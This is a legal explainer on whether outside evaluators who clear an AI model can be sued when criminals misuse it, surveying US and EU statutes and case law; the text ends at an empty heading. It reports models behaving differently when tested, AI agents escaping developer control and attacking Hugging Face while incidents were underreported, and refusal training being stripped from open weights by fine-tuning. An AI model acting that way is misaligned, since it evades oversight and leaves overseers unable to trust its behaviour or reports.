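# Liability of evaluators who clear an AI model that is later used to cause harm

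## How an AI model is cleared, and who could sue the evaluator

Developers of large AI models increasingly let outsiders test their products. An evaluator is an outside person or body that tests an AI model, or audits its developer's safeguards, and reports a judgement. It might check whether a model could help with a cyberattack, or whether the developer could keep thieves from copying it. If an evaluator wrongly finds the risk acceptable, the developer may release the model because of that finding, and a criminal may then use the model to injure people who had never heard of the developer or the evaluator. Those people will seek compensation. The criminal usually cannot pay, and the developer may have a legal defence or no money left, so the evaluator is an obvious defendant. There is little law on whether a claim against it should succeed.

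### Who evaluates, and who pays

Small specialist groups get some of the closest looks at the most capable models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four that will work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms of such work are often secret, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out many of them. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no fee. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. It also approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on their requests for further access, and may request redactions before the report is published.

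Companies pay the audit and certification firms that examine them. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, describes large accountancy firms moving into this market alongside small newcomers that specialise in one technical question or one law. Lawyers call such firms gatekeepers, meaning outside parties that can block misconduct by refusing their approval. In theory, a gatekeeper with many clients has more to lose from a ruined reputation than it could gain by indulging any one of them. Langenbucher notes that this no longer holds when one client's fees grow large enough, or when outsiders cannot tell that the gatekeeper failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls on the industry to look urgently for ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit.

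Governments also test models, at public expense. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work.

### Report, certificate, opinion

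These bodies produce different things, and an injured person's chances depend a good deal on which one the evaluator signed.

In a test report on one model, the evaluator describes only what the model did when given particular tasks. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Many risks, however, depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In an experiment Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied only who the model was supposedly talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously.

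A certificate of conformity is a declaration that a model, a product or a company meets a written requirement. For example, the American accountants' institute and the firm AIUC now offer a package that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with a certificate for AI agents, with retesting every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a promising step, but runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance. Several American proposals would have independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private evaluators approved by a government, do the certifying. In the European Union, this is done by notified bodies, which member states designate to check products against EU safety law before sale.

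An opinion on a developer's safeguards concerns the company, including who can access the model, whether monitors cover all its uses, and how staff respond to warnings. Brundage and colleagues favour this wider view because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. They grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best current audits reach only the lowest level. Only at the highest level, which they think is not yet feasible, could an auditor rule out material deception by the company.

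Few of these products are clearances. A clearance is a finding that a model or its safeguards meet a stated requirement, where release depends on that finding in law or in practice. A test report usually isn't a clearance, because the evaluator describes the model's behaviour without measuring it against a requirement. It can become one if the developer has promised not to release a model that scores above some threshold. A certificate does state that a requirement has been met, but it is a clearance only if a law, or a customer the developer can't risk losing, makes release depend on it. An opinion on safeguards may or may not be a clearance. Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, but no release depends on their approval, so that work is not a clearance. Government testing in the United States is not currently a legal clearance either. The review framework that President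 Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The distinction matters in court because an evaluator whose approval nobody needed can argue that its mistake changed nothing.

The main American commitment to outside assessment leaves this point open. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (some accounts list its parent, SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Desai objects that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires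 or how to handle conflicts of interest. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the pledge remains voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. OpenAI presents its four agreements as honouring the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. If that reading is right, a developer can satisfy the accord without anyone clearing its models. Any binding requirements come from statutes.

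### Why open weights make it worse

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and alter it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse, ban a customer, and patch or withdraw the model. A company that publishes them loses most of this control, because users can run the model on their own machines. The model may still refuse dangerous requests because it was trained to, but people with modest skill and computing power can often remove that behavior by training the model on examples in which it complies. No one can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

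A published model's refusal to help with an attack is poor evidence of what it will do after somebody has retrained it. A competent evaluator therefore needs to find out what the model can do once the refusals are gone. Evaluators can test this. Under the CAISI agreements, developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed for this kind of work.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend that findings lapse when the assumptions behind them fail. When a finding lapses, the developer can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but can do little more than issue a warning about an open-weight model. The evaluator of an open-weight model therefore effectively has only one chance to be right.

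### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer pays an accredited evaluator, meaning one that a public authority has licensed, designated or registered for such work, $2 million to evaluate an open-weight model. The evaluator omits a test that a careful evaluator would have run, and clears the model. The developer releases it, and six months later a criminal alters the model and uses it to cause $500 million of injury and damage.

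These facts establish that the evaluator was careless, but not that its carelessness caused the harm. The missing test might not have revealed the danger. The developer might have released the model anyway, or the criminal might have caused the same harm with a different model.

### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims against the evaluator would be for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by breaching a duty of care. The claimant has to establish four elements:

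- **Duty.** The law obliged the evaluator to take reasonable care towards this person, or towards a class of people that includes them.
- **Breach.** The evaluator did less than a reasonably careful evaluator would have done.
- **Causation.** The breach brought about the harm, closely enough for the law to count it.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

A claim against the evaluator fails unless the claimant proves duty, breach, causation and damage. In the hypothetical case, the damage is clear and the omitted test establishes breach, so the parties would dispute duty and causation. In real cases, breach would also be harder to prove because, as Krywko reports, no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit.

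Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Manufacturers of defective products often face it. Under strict liability, an evaluator might have to pay damages even if it had run every sensible test, though the claimant would still have to show a causal link between the clearance and the harm. Scholars of financial gatekeepers have argued for years over whether liability for negligence is enough. Langenbucher reviews that debate and thinks strict liability is poorly suited to AI.

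Legislators can also remove or limit liability by protecting the evaluator or the developer, and the two protections are easily confused. Evaluator immunity bars some or all claims against the evaluator. In the hypothetical case, complete immunity would end the victims' claim against the evaluator even if it had been careless. Developer protection is a defence, or a presumption of reasonable care, that a developer gains by being certified. It does not protect the evaluator and may well make its position worse, because victims who cannot recover from the developer have more reason to sue whoever issued the certificate. If the evaluator were also immune, the victims might be able to sue only the criminal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns in general terms that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people.

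Researchers often ask for a different protection, a safe harbour against legal action by the developer. Someone who probes a model for flaws may break its terms of use, or arguably a computer-misuse law, and wants assurance that the company will not sue over honest testing. That protection need not affect the rights of injured third parties. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practice and the rules avoid a "liability gap". The scope of these safe harbours matters because a loosely drafted clause meant to protect a volunteer tester could also excuse the $2 million evaluator.

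### Who might sue

The injured strangers, such as patients in a hospital whose computers the criminal shut down, have the most sympathetic claim and perhaps the most difficult one. They would allege that a careful evaluator would have run the missing test, that the result would have stopped the release, and that they would then not have been harmed. They had no contract with the evaluator and almost certainly never read its report, so they cannot argue that it misled them. Their case must rest on the danger that a careless clearance creates for people in their position.

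The developer's claim is simpler to state because it has a contract with the evaluator. It would sue for breach of contract or professional negligence, arguing that it paid for a competent evaluation and did not get one. It would try to recover whatever it had paid to victims, along with its own lost business. The evaluator would reply that the developer built the model and knew far more about it, and would point to any clause in the contract that limits the evaluator's liability.

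Investors and business customers who read the report and acted on it would usually sue for negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement to someone the speaker should have expected to rely on it), or for fraud if the evaluator knew the statement was false. Much would depend on what the assessment covered. Desai observes that when major risks fall outside an assessment, customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. These plaintiffs' losses would mostly be financial, and courts tend to be warier of claims for financial loss than of claims for physical injury.

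The state could act even if it suffered no injury itself. A regulator might withdraw the evaluator's accreditation or seek a penalty. A prosecutor or attorney general might allege that the evaluator deceived the public about how thoroughly it tests.

It is hard to establish whether anyone has yet sued an evaluator over a cleared model. No such case is well known, but a claim that settled early or went to private arbitration might not be. The prominent suit of late 2026 is against a developer. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities over a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the platform over about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the claims as unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning interference with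 rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, after publicly disclosing only 27. The state wants court orders to stop the practices, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

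An attorney general could try using the unfair-competition theory against an evaluator that advertised rigour but skipped tests. The OpenAI case is very different from the hypothetical one, though, because the agents were experimental models in OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests and no outside criminal had altered them. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

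## Read the evaluation statute: California, Congress, New York and the European Union

A lawyer on either side of a claim against an evaluator would start with the statute under which the evaluator worked, because it might settle the claim before a court has to consider duty or causation. California's new law and the European Union's AI Act both leave victims to sue under ordinary negligence law. A bill in Congress would take away nearly all of that right to sue, though perhaps only after the largest disasters.

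### California

Senate Bill 813 originally offered AI developers some protection from liability if they volunteered to have a private body certify that they met a heightened standard of care. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the idea, which a nonprofit called Fathom had promoted. The March 2025 version gave certified developers immunity from civil claims. Under that version, the victims in the hypothetical case would have lost their claim against the developer because the private body had carelessly certified it.

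By May a rebuttable presumption had replaced the immunity, according to the official digests of each version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care if the model held a designated body's certification at the time of the injury. Victims could still win by proving that the developer was careless, which they normally have to prove anyway, so the presumption would have protected developers much less than immunity. It would also have drawn attention to the evaluator, since one natural way to rebut the presumption is to show that the certifier did its job badly.

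The change seems to have come out of the Senate Judiciary Committee. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that a committee approved the bill by 10 votes to none on 29 April 2025, subject to amendments that followed two days later. The Appropriations Committee then held the bill on 23 May, which stopped it for the year. The obvious objection to both early versions is that a private certifier would decide how well its customer was protected against claims by people who had no say in choosing the certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's general warning about schemes that protect companies more than people applies well to both versions.

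Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, told Axios in October 2025 that a new version of the bill would change the type of legal protection it offered. When the bill came back in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. It instead proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety, which would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to an analysis for the California Legislature, one of the IVOs' duties was to "ensure" that developers exercised heightened care. A victim could have cited that word in court to argue that an evaluator owed a duty to the people whom the developers' care was meant to protect.

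The Legislature dropped both the commission and that duty, and gave the commission's work to the existing Government Operations Agency. It passed the bill on 30 August, with six votes against in the Assembly and none in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026 as chapter 179, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

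GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. Those procedures must take account of departures from appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. An IVO may take a market-rate fee from the company it examines, but the fee may not depend on the result. The chapter sets no fines and gives injured people no new right to sue.

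Section 8898.4 is the only section that still addresses liability. Under its first part, the chapter does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". The wording isn't confined to developers, so an evaluator could rely on it too, though the protection would be limited. A claimant could not argue that a departure from the standard is enough to establish liability under the chapter, but could still offer it as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence suit.

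The second part of the section is all that remains of the original bargain. When someone alleges that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the chapter is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore show the jury its audit, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The clause does not appear to help an evaluator, which neither develops nor modifies the model. An evaluator does use the model to test it, but that use would not have caused the injury, and victims would be complaining about what the evaluator reported.

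In the hypothetical case, SB 813 would leave the victims free to sue the evaluator in a California court, and the evaluator could also lose its designation. The developer would probably point to the audit as evidence that it took care. The victims would reply that the audit did not follow the standard because a test was missing. Both sides would want the evaluator's working papers, even if nobody had sued the evaluator.

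Some evaluations may fall outside the scheme. A mid-2026 version that the California State Assembly analysed would have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of compliance with state law. The final definition covers only audits of internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. A laboratory test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack might not qualify unless another California statute makes that test part of compliance. Since developers don't have to hire an IVO, SB 813 does not by itself make an IVO's approval a clearance.

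Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The registry is due by 2029. AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly than SB 813 does, because it imposes duties of independence backed by penalties. The penalties go to the state, so they would not compensate victims. A victim might still use a breach of the duty of independence to challenge the auditor's judgement, although a conflict of interest does not prove that a particular test was careless.

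### Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require two kinds of outside examination, and the two kinds of examiner would face very different risks.

The more common one is a compliance audit, in which every large frontier developer would have to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. A developer is large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor must be competent, and neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs no licence, and the bill gives it no immunity.

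The other examination applies only to very large developers, with thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. They would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would have the harder task of judging whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would report at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

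The bill lets developers release a model without the IVO's approval. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model. The evaluation is compulsory, but it is not legally a clearance. It could easily become one in practice if developers decided that releasing a model over an IVO's written objection was too dangerous.

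#### Losing the licence

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models the IVO verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, even if nobody shows that the IVO was careless. To keep its licence, the IVO must show that it identified the defect in a report, that it recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to carry out that fix and not from any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

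This gives an IVO a good reason to write down its worries. It may also tempt an IVO to recommend more fixes than it thinks necessary, since a long list offers the best protection later. An IVO would not automatically lose its licence after a catastrophe, because the test weighs a model's benefits against its risks, and a well-judged risk can still turn out badly. An official deciding the matter a month after a disaster might find it hard to distinguish a well-judged risk from a poorly judged one.

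The IVO's lead partner must sign each report and certify that it is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the assessment followed the regulations. The bill also forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission, but sets no fine for doing so. The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply to developers. A dishonest IVO could lose its licence for failing to meet its obligations, and could presumably be prosecuted under the general federal law against lying to the government, since the reports go to the Under Secretary.

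#### Immunity

Subsection (q) of section 5 makes a licensed IVO immune, under federal and state law, from "all claims for loss" that arise because a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed has materialized. That wording seems to cover a developer's claim for breach of contract as well as victims' claims for negligence.

The one exception is for people who suffer death or serious physical injury because of the IVO's willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, which shields makers of vaccines and other countermeasures in a public health emergency. Under that definition, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. Neither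 negligence nor recklessness meets this standard.

The procedure is nearly as demanding. Claimants must sue in federal court and prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil claims usually require. They cannot get the IVO's documents until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request. This makes it harder for claimants to show what the IVO's staff knew and intended, since much of the evidence would be in its files. As a matter of law, an IVO that acted consistently with its statutory obligations and the official guidelines has not committed willful misconduct.

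The evaluator in the hypothetical case, which carelessly left out a test, would owe nothing if this clause applied. The hospital whose computers the criminal destroyed could not recover damages even if the evaluator had lied, because the exception does not cover property. The FRONTIER Act also has no counterpart to the government fund that came with the 2005 statute to compensate people injured by the countermeasures.

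The clause may not apply to the hypothetical case, however. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The hypothetical attack cost $500 million. Unless it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the victims could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized and that ordinary negligence law applied. On that reading, an evaluator could be fully liable for a $500 million attack but almost immune from liability for a $2 billion one.

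The evaluator's lawyers would argue that the definition measures the size of the risk, even if the resulting loss is smaller. On their reading, a model that could have helped cause $5 billion of damage posed a catastrophic risk, and that risk materialized although the criminal caused only a tenth of that damage. Both readings are reasonable. The lawyers' reading avoids the odd result but extends the immunity much further.

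The victims' lawyers would have other openings:

- **The alteration.** The immunity covers risks of a model "assessed by the IVO", and the criminal used an altered copy. The bill's section on emergency orders expressly extends to modified models, while the immunity clause has no such extension. The evaluator would answer that alteration is one of the risks of publishing the weights. It could add that the bill itself counts the release of weights as a substantial modification that may call for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk.
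- **The people.** The clause protects "an IVO", meaning the licensed organization. It does not mention employees, or the lead partner who personally certified the report. The vaccine statute expressly protects its covered persons' officials, agents and employees. A subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the IVO, but the clause that provides for this goes on to speak only of obligations.
- **The client.** The bill defines an assessment as a review of a very large developer. An IVO that did similar work for a smaller company would probably not be immune for it.

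A court might well reject all of these arguments. Congress could settle most of them by adding a few words, and an IVO's insurer would probably want Congress to do so.

#### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had published a longer draft on 4 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) puts it at 269 pages, most of them on other subjects such as the workforce and cybersecurity. The draft contained the immunity in almost the same words as the July bill. Its text followed the vaccine statute so closely that a claimant would have had to describe misconduct relating to "the covered countermeasure administered to or used by the person". The July bill drops the whole paragraph containing that phrase, which would have required claimants to set out every element of their case in detail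 at the start.

In other respects the June draft was harder on IVOs. An IVO would have lost its licence if a model it verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, even if it had warned the developer. The sponsors added an exception for such warnings in July. The June draft also required any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to use an IVO. Under the July bill, many companies of that size would need only the unlicensed compliance auditor, so fewer evaluations would carry immunity.

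By contrast, a change to the definition of catastrophic risk widened the immunity. In the June version, a cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, or had escaped the control of its developer or user. The July bill adds help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", which covers a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital, the kind of misuse in the hypothetical case. The sponsors may have wanted IVOs to look for this danger, but the same definition sets the limits of the immunity, so the immunity also covers every danger they add to the evaluator's task.

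The June provisions on IVOs, including the immunity, were to lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July bill has no such limit.

#### State law and the bill's prospects

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Generally applicable laws would survive, which should include the negligence law under which victims sue developers. Because the section covers obligations on developers, California could probably keep regulating auditors under AB 1405. The immunity clause would defeat victims' state-law claims against an IVO regardless of what section 9 allows.

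The sponsors have not advertised the immunity. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers the IVOs' licences, referrals and subcontractors, and the ban on misrepresentation, but omits the immunity. Fathom welcomed the bill for holding both AI companies and their verifiers accountable, and pointed to the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". That fairly describes a verifier's accountability to the government, but the immunity shields the verifier from accountability to people who are injured. A reader would not learn this from either document.

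The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. The immunity clause may still matter, because sponsors commonly reintroduce bills and this wording has appeared in two drafts with little change.

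### New York

The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced on 29 July, would require each large frontier developer to hire a third-party verifier every year, but would leave the verifier's liability to the courts. The verifier would report on whether the developer had followed its own safety framework and whether the developer's statements to the public and to officials were inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

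Until 2029 a developer could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 1 January 2029 it could use only verifiers accredited by a state office. The office would set rules for revoking accreditation, and could bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave. The bill's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, would apply to developers.

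The bill neither authorizes nor bars suits against verifiers, so New York's ordinary law would apply, and victims would have to persuade a court that the verifier owed them a duty of care. Customers and investors might find that easier than under the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, because the verifier itself, rather than the developer, must publish a summary of its report within 60 days. A verifier that addresses the public in its own name will find it harder to argue that it wrote only for its client.

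Illinois would require audits before New York does. DLA Piper noted in June that Illinois had passed a frontier AI law that requires third-party audits and that the governor was expected to sign, while Virginia had only told officials to study whether IVOs would work. By July, Trahan's office had listed the Illinois measure among the state statutes that the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace.

### The European Union

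The EU has the oldest system of private certification of the four, and the AI Act of 2024 extends it to AI. The Act's notified bodies have a narrower role than their American counterparts would have. They assess only high-risk AI systems, meaning those for particular sensitive uses, and the provider can usually do the assessment itself. Among the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include hiring and credit scoring, only biometric systems may need a notified body, and their providers can often avoid one by following harmonised technical standards. When AI is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, the notified body that already examines the product under other EU law also examines the AI.

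Where the law requires a notified body's certificate, that certificate is a true clearance, because the provider may not put the system on the market without it. Under the Act, a member state can restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation. It can also fine a body that breaches its main obligations up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act provides for fines on evaluators.

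Article 31(9) is the Act's only provision on what a notified body might owe in damages. It requires the body to take out "appropriate liability insurance" for its conformity assessments, unless the member state assumes the liability under national law or carries out the assessment itself. The article does not specify whose claims the policy must cover. The insurance might be meant to protect the manufacturer who pays for a certificate and then has to withdraw the product, the patient whom the product injures, or both.

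The insurance requirement does not itself give victims a claim. A liability policy pays only if some other rule makes the policyholder liable, and the AI Act contains no such rule. Still, the legislators who required the insurance presumably thought that somebody could hold a notified body liable. National courts have to decide who can, as they did when women sued the certifier of the PIP breast implants under similar rules for medical devices. The article also sets no minimum sum for the insurance.

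None of this would apply to the evaluator in the hypothetical case, because the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must itself evaluate the model and reduce the risk. The European Commission enforces these rules, and may test a model or appoint independent experts to do so. Notified bodies have no role. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, signatories agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. The Act does not require these evaluators to be designated or insured, and it does not protect them from lawsuits.

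The new Product Liability Directive, also of 2024, is one of two directives that might have filled the gap, but it does not include certifiers or testers among its possible defendants. Those are manufacturers, component makers, importers, authorised representatives, warehousing and delivery firms, distributors and some online platforms. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, so a company that supplies a defective AI system can be strictly liable for the injury it causes. Victims can still sue a certifier for negligence under national law, because the directive leaves fault-based claims alone, but its rules that help claimants prove their case do not apply to those claims.

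The directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for professional purposes, so a hospital could not claim for its computers. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That might exempt a company that gives away a model's weights, depending on how the company profits from the release.

The Commission proposed the other measure, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Once a claimant had shown that a defendant breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach affected what the AI system did. The Commission designed it for claims against providers and users of AI, but the draft defined a defendant as any person facing a claim for damages, so a claimant might have tried to use it against a notified body. The Commission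 announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year. European victims who want to sue an evaluator therefore depend on each member state's negligence law.

### The laws side by side

"Yes" in the fourth column means the text does not bar the claim. The general law determines whether the claim would succeed.

| Law or bill | Is evaluation mandatory? | Sanctions the evaluator can face | Can victims sue it? | Is it immune? |
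|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | No | Loss of IVO designation under SB 813; penalties under AB 1405 | Yes, under ordinary state law | SB 813 grants no immunity |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs (bill) | Yes, for very large developers | Loss of licence, unless it warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix | After a catastrophic risk materializes, only for death or serious physical injury through willful misconduct; otherwise yes | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
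| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditors (bill) | Yes, for large developers | None in the bill | Yes, under ordinary state law | No |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Yes, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Loss of licence, even if it had warned the developer | As for IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, with stricter rules of pleading | Yes, but the provision lapses after three years |
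| New York, A. 11636 (bill) | Yes, every year, for large developers | Loss of accreditation, from 2029 | Yes, under ordinary state law | No |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies (high-risk systems) | Only for some systems | Fines; loss of designation | National law decides | No |
| EU AI Act, outside evaluators of general-purpose models | No, though the voluntary code calls for them | None specific to evaluators | National law decides | No |

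## Decide whether the evaluator owed a duty to the injured person

If no statute bars the claim, the victims' next problem is that they had no contract with the evaluator. Courts once rejected most claims over careless work when the claimant lacked privity, meaning a contract with whoever did the work. They have since relaxed that rule, much further for physical harm than for financial loss. The hypothetical case involves both. Some patients were physically injured when the hospital's computers failed, the hospital lost income, and the developer's share price fell.

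### Financial loss

New York's highest court set a strict rule in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm had certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern, a rubber importer, and supplied 32 numbered copies. The firm knew that Stern would show them to lenders and others, but not which ones. The balance sheet put the company's net worth at more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent, and its staff had invented about $700,000 of the money that customers supposedly owed it. Ultramares, a finance company, required a certified balance sheet before it would lend to Stern. It received one of the copies, made loans, and lost money when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

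Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit careless, but held that the accountants owed Ultramares no duty of care. Otherwise, he wrote, a single blunder might expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He distinguished an earlier case, *Glanzer v. Shepard*, in which the same court had made public weighers pay for misstating the weight of some beans. The weighers' job was to guide the buyer, to whom they had given their certificate, whereas the accountants had worked mainly for Stern.

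Cardozo treated fraud differently, holding that the accountants owed lenders a duty not to deceive them. He counted it as fraud to certify something as a known fact without knowing it. He ordered a new trial of that claim because a jury might find that nobody had checked the invented sales against the company's books. An AI evaluator that certifies it ran a test it skipped would face similar claims from customers and lenders who relied on the certificate. The injured strangers could not easily bring such a claim because they never saw the certificate.

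Many American courts now follow a somewhat more generous rule, section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatements are summaries of American common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and are not binding until a court adopts them. Under section 552, a professional who carelessly supplies false information for use in business can be liable for the financial loss of a limited group of people if he intends to guide that group or knows that his client will pass the information on to it. He need not know their names, but their loss must come from relying on the information in the transaction he had in mind or a substantially similar one. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule for auditors in 1992, while New York's courts have stayed closer to Cardozo's rule.

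If the evaluator knew that the developer would send the evaluator's report to a few banks that were deciding whether to build on the model, a bank that lost money by relying on the report could probably sue under section 552, but an investor who found the report online and bought the developer's shares probably could not.

English law draws a similar line. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), Caparo sued the auditors of Fidelity, a company it had bought shares in and then taken over. Caparo alleged that Fidelity's accounts showed a pre-tax profit of about £1.3 million when they should have shown a loss of over £400,000. The House of Lords assumed that a takeover bid had been highly probable and that any bidder would rely on the accounts, but still held that the auditors owed no duty to Caparo, either as an outside investor or as a shareholder buying more shares.

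Lord Bridge, who gave the leading speech, said that someone who makes a careless statement can be liable for financial loss only if he knows that it will reach the claimant, or an identifiable class that includes the claimant, in connection with a particular kind of transaction. He must also know that the claimant is very likely to rely on it in deciding whether to go ahead. Fidelity's auditors had reported so that shareholders could hold the directors to account at the annual meeting, and nobody had asked them to advise people on buying shares.

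Lord Bridge added that a court must always ask what kind of damage the defendant had to guard against. An AI evaluator that agreed to test only whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon could therefore argue that it never took responsibility for cyberattacks. The evaluator in the hypothetical case can't argue this if the missing test was part of the job it accepted.

### Physical injury

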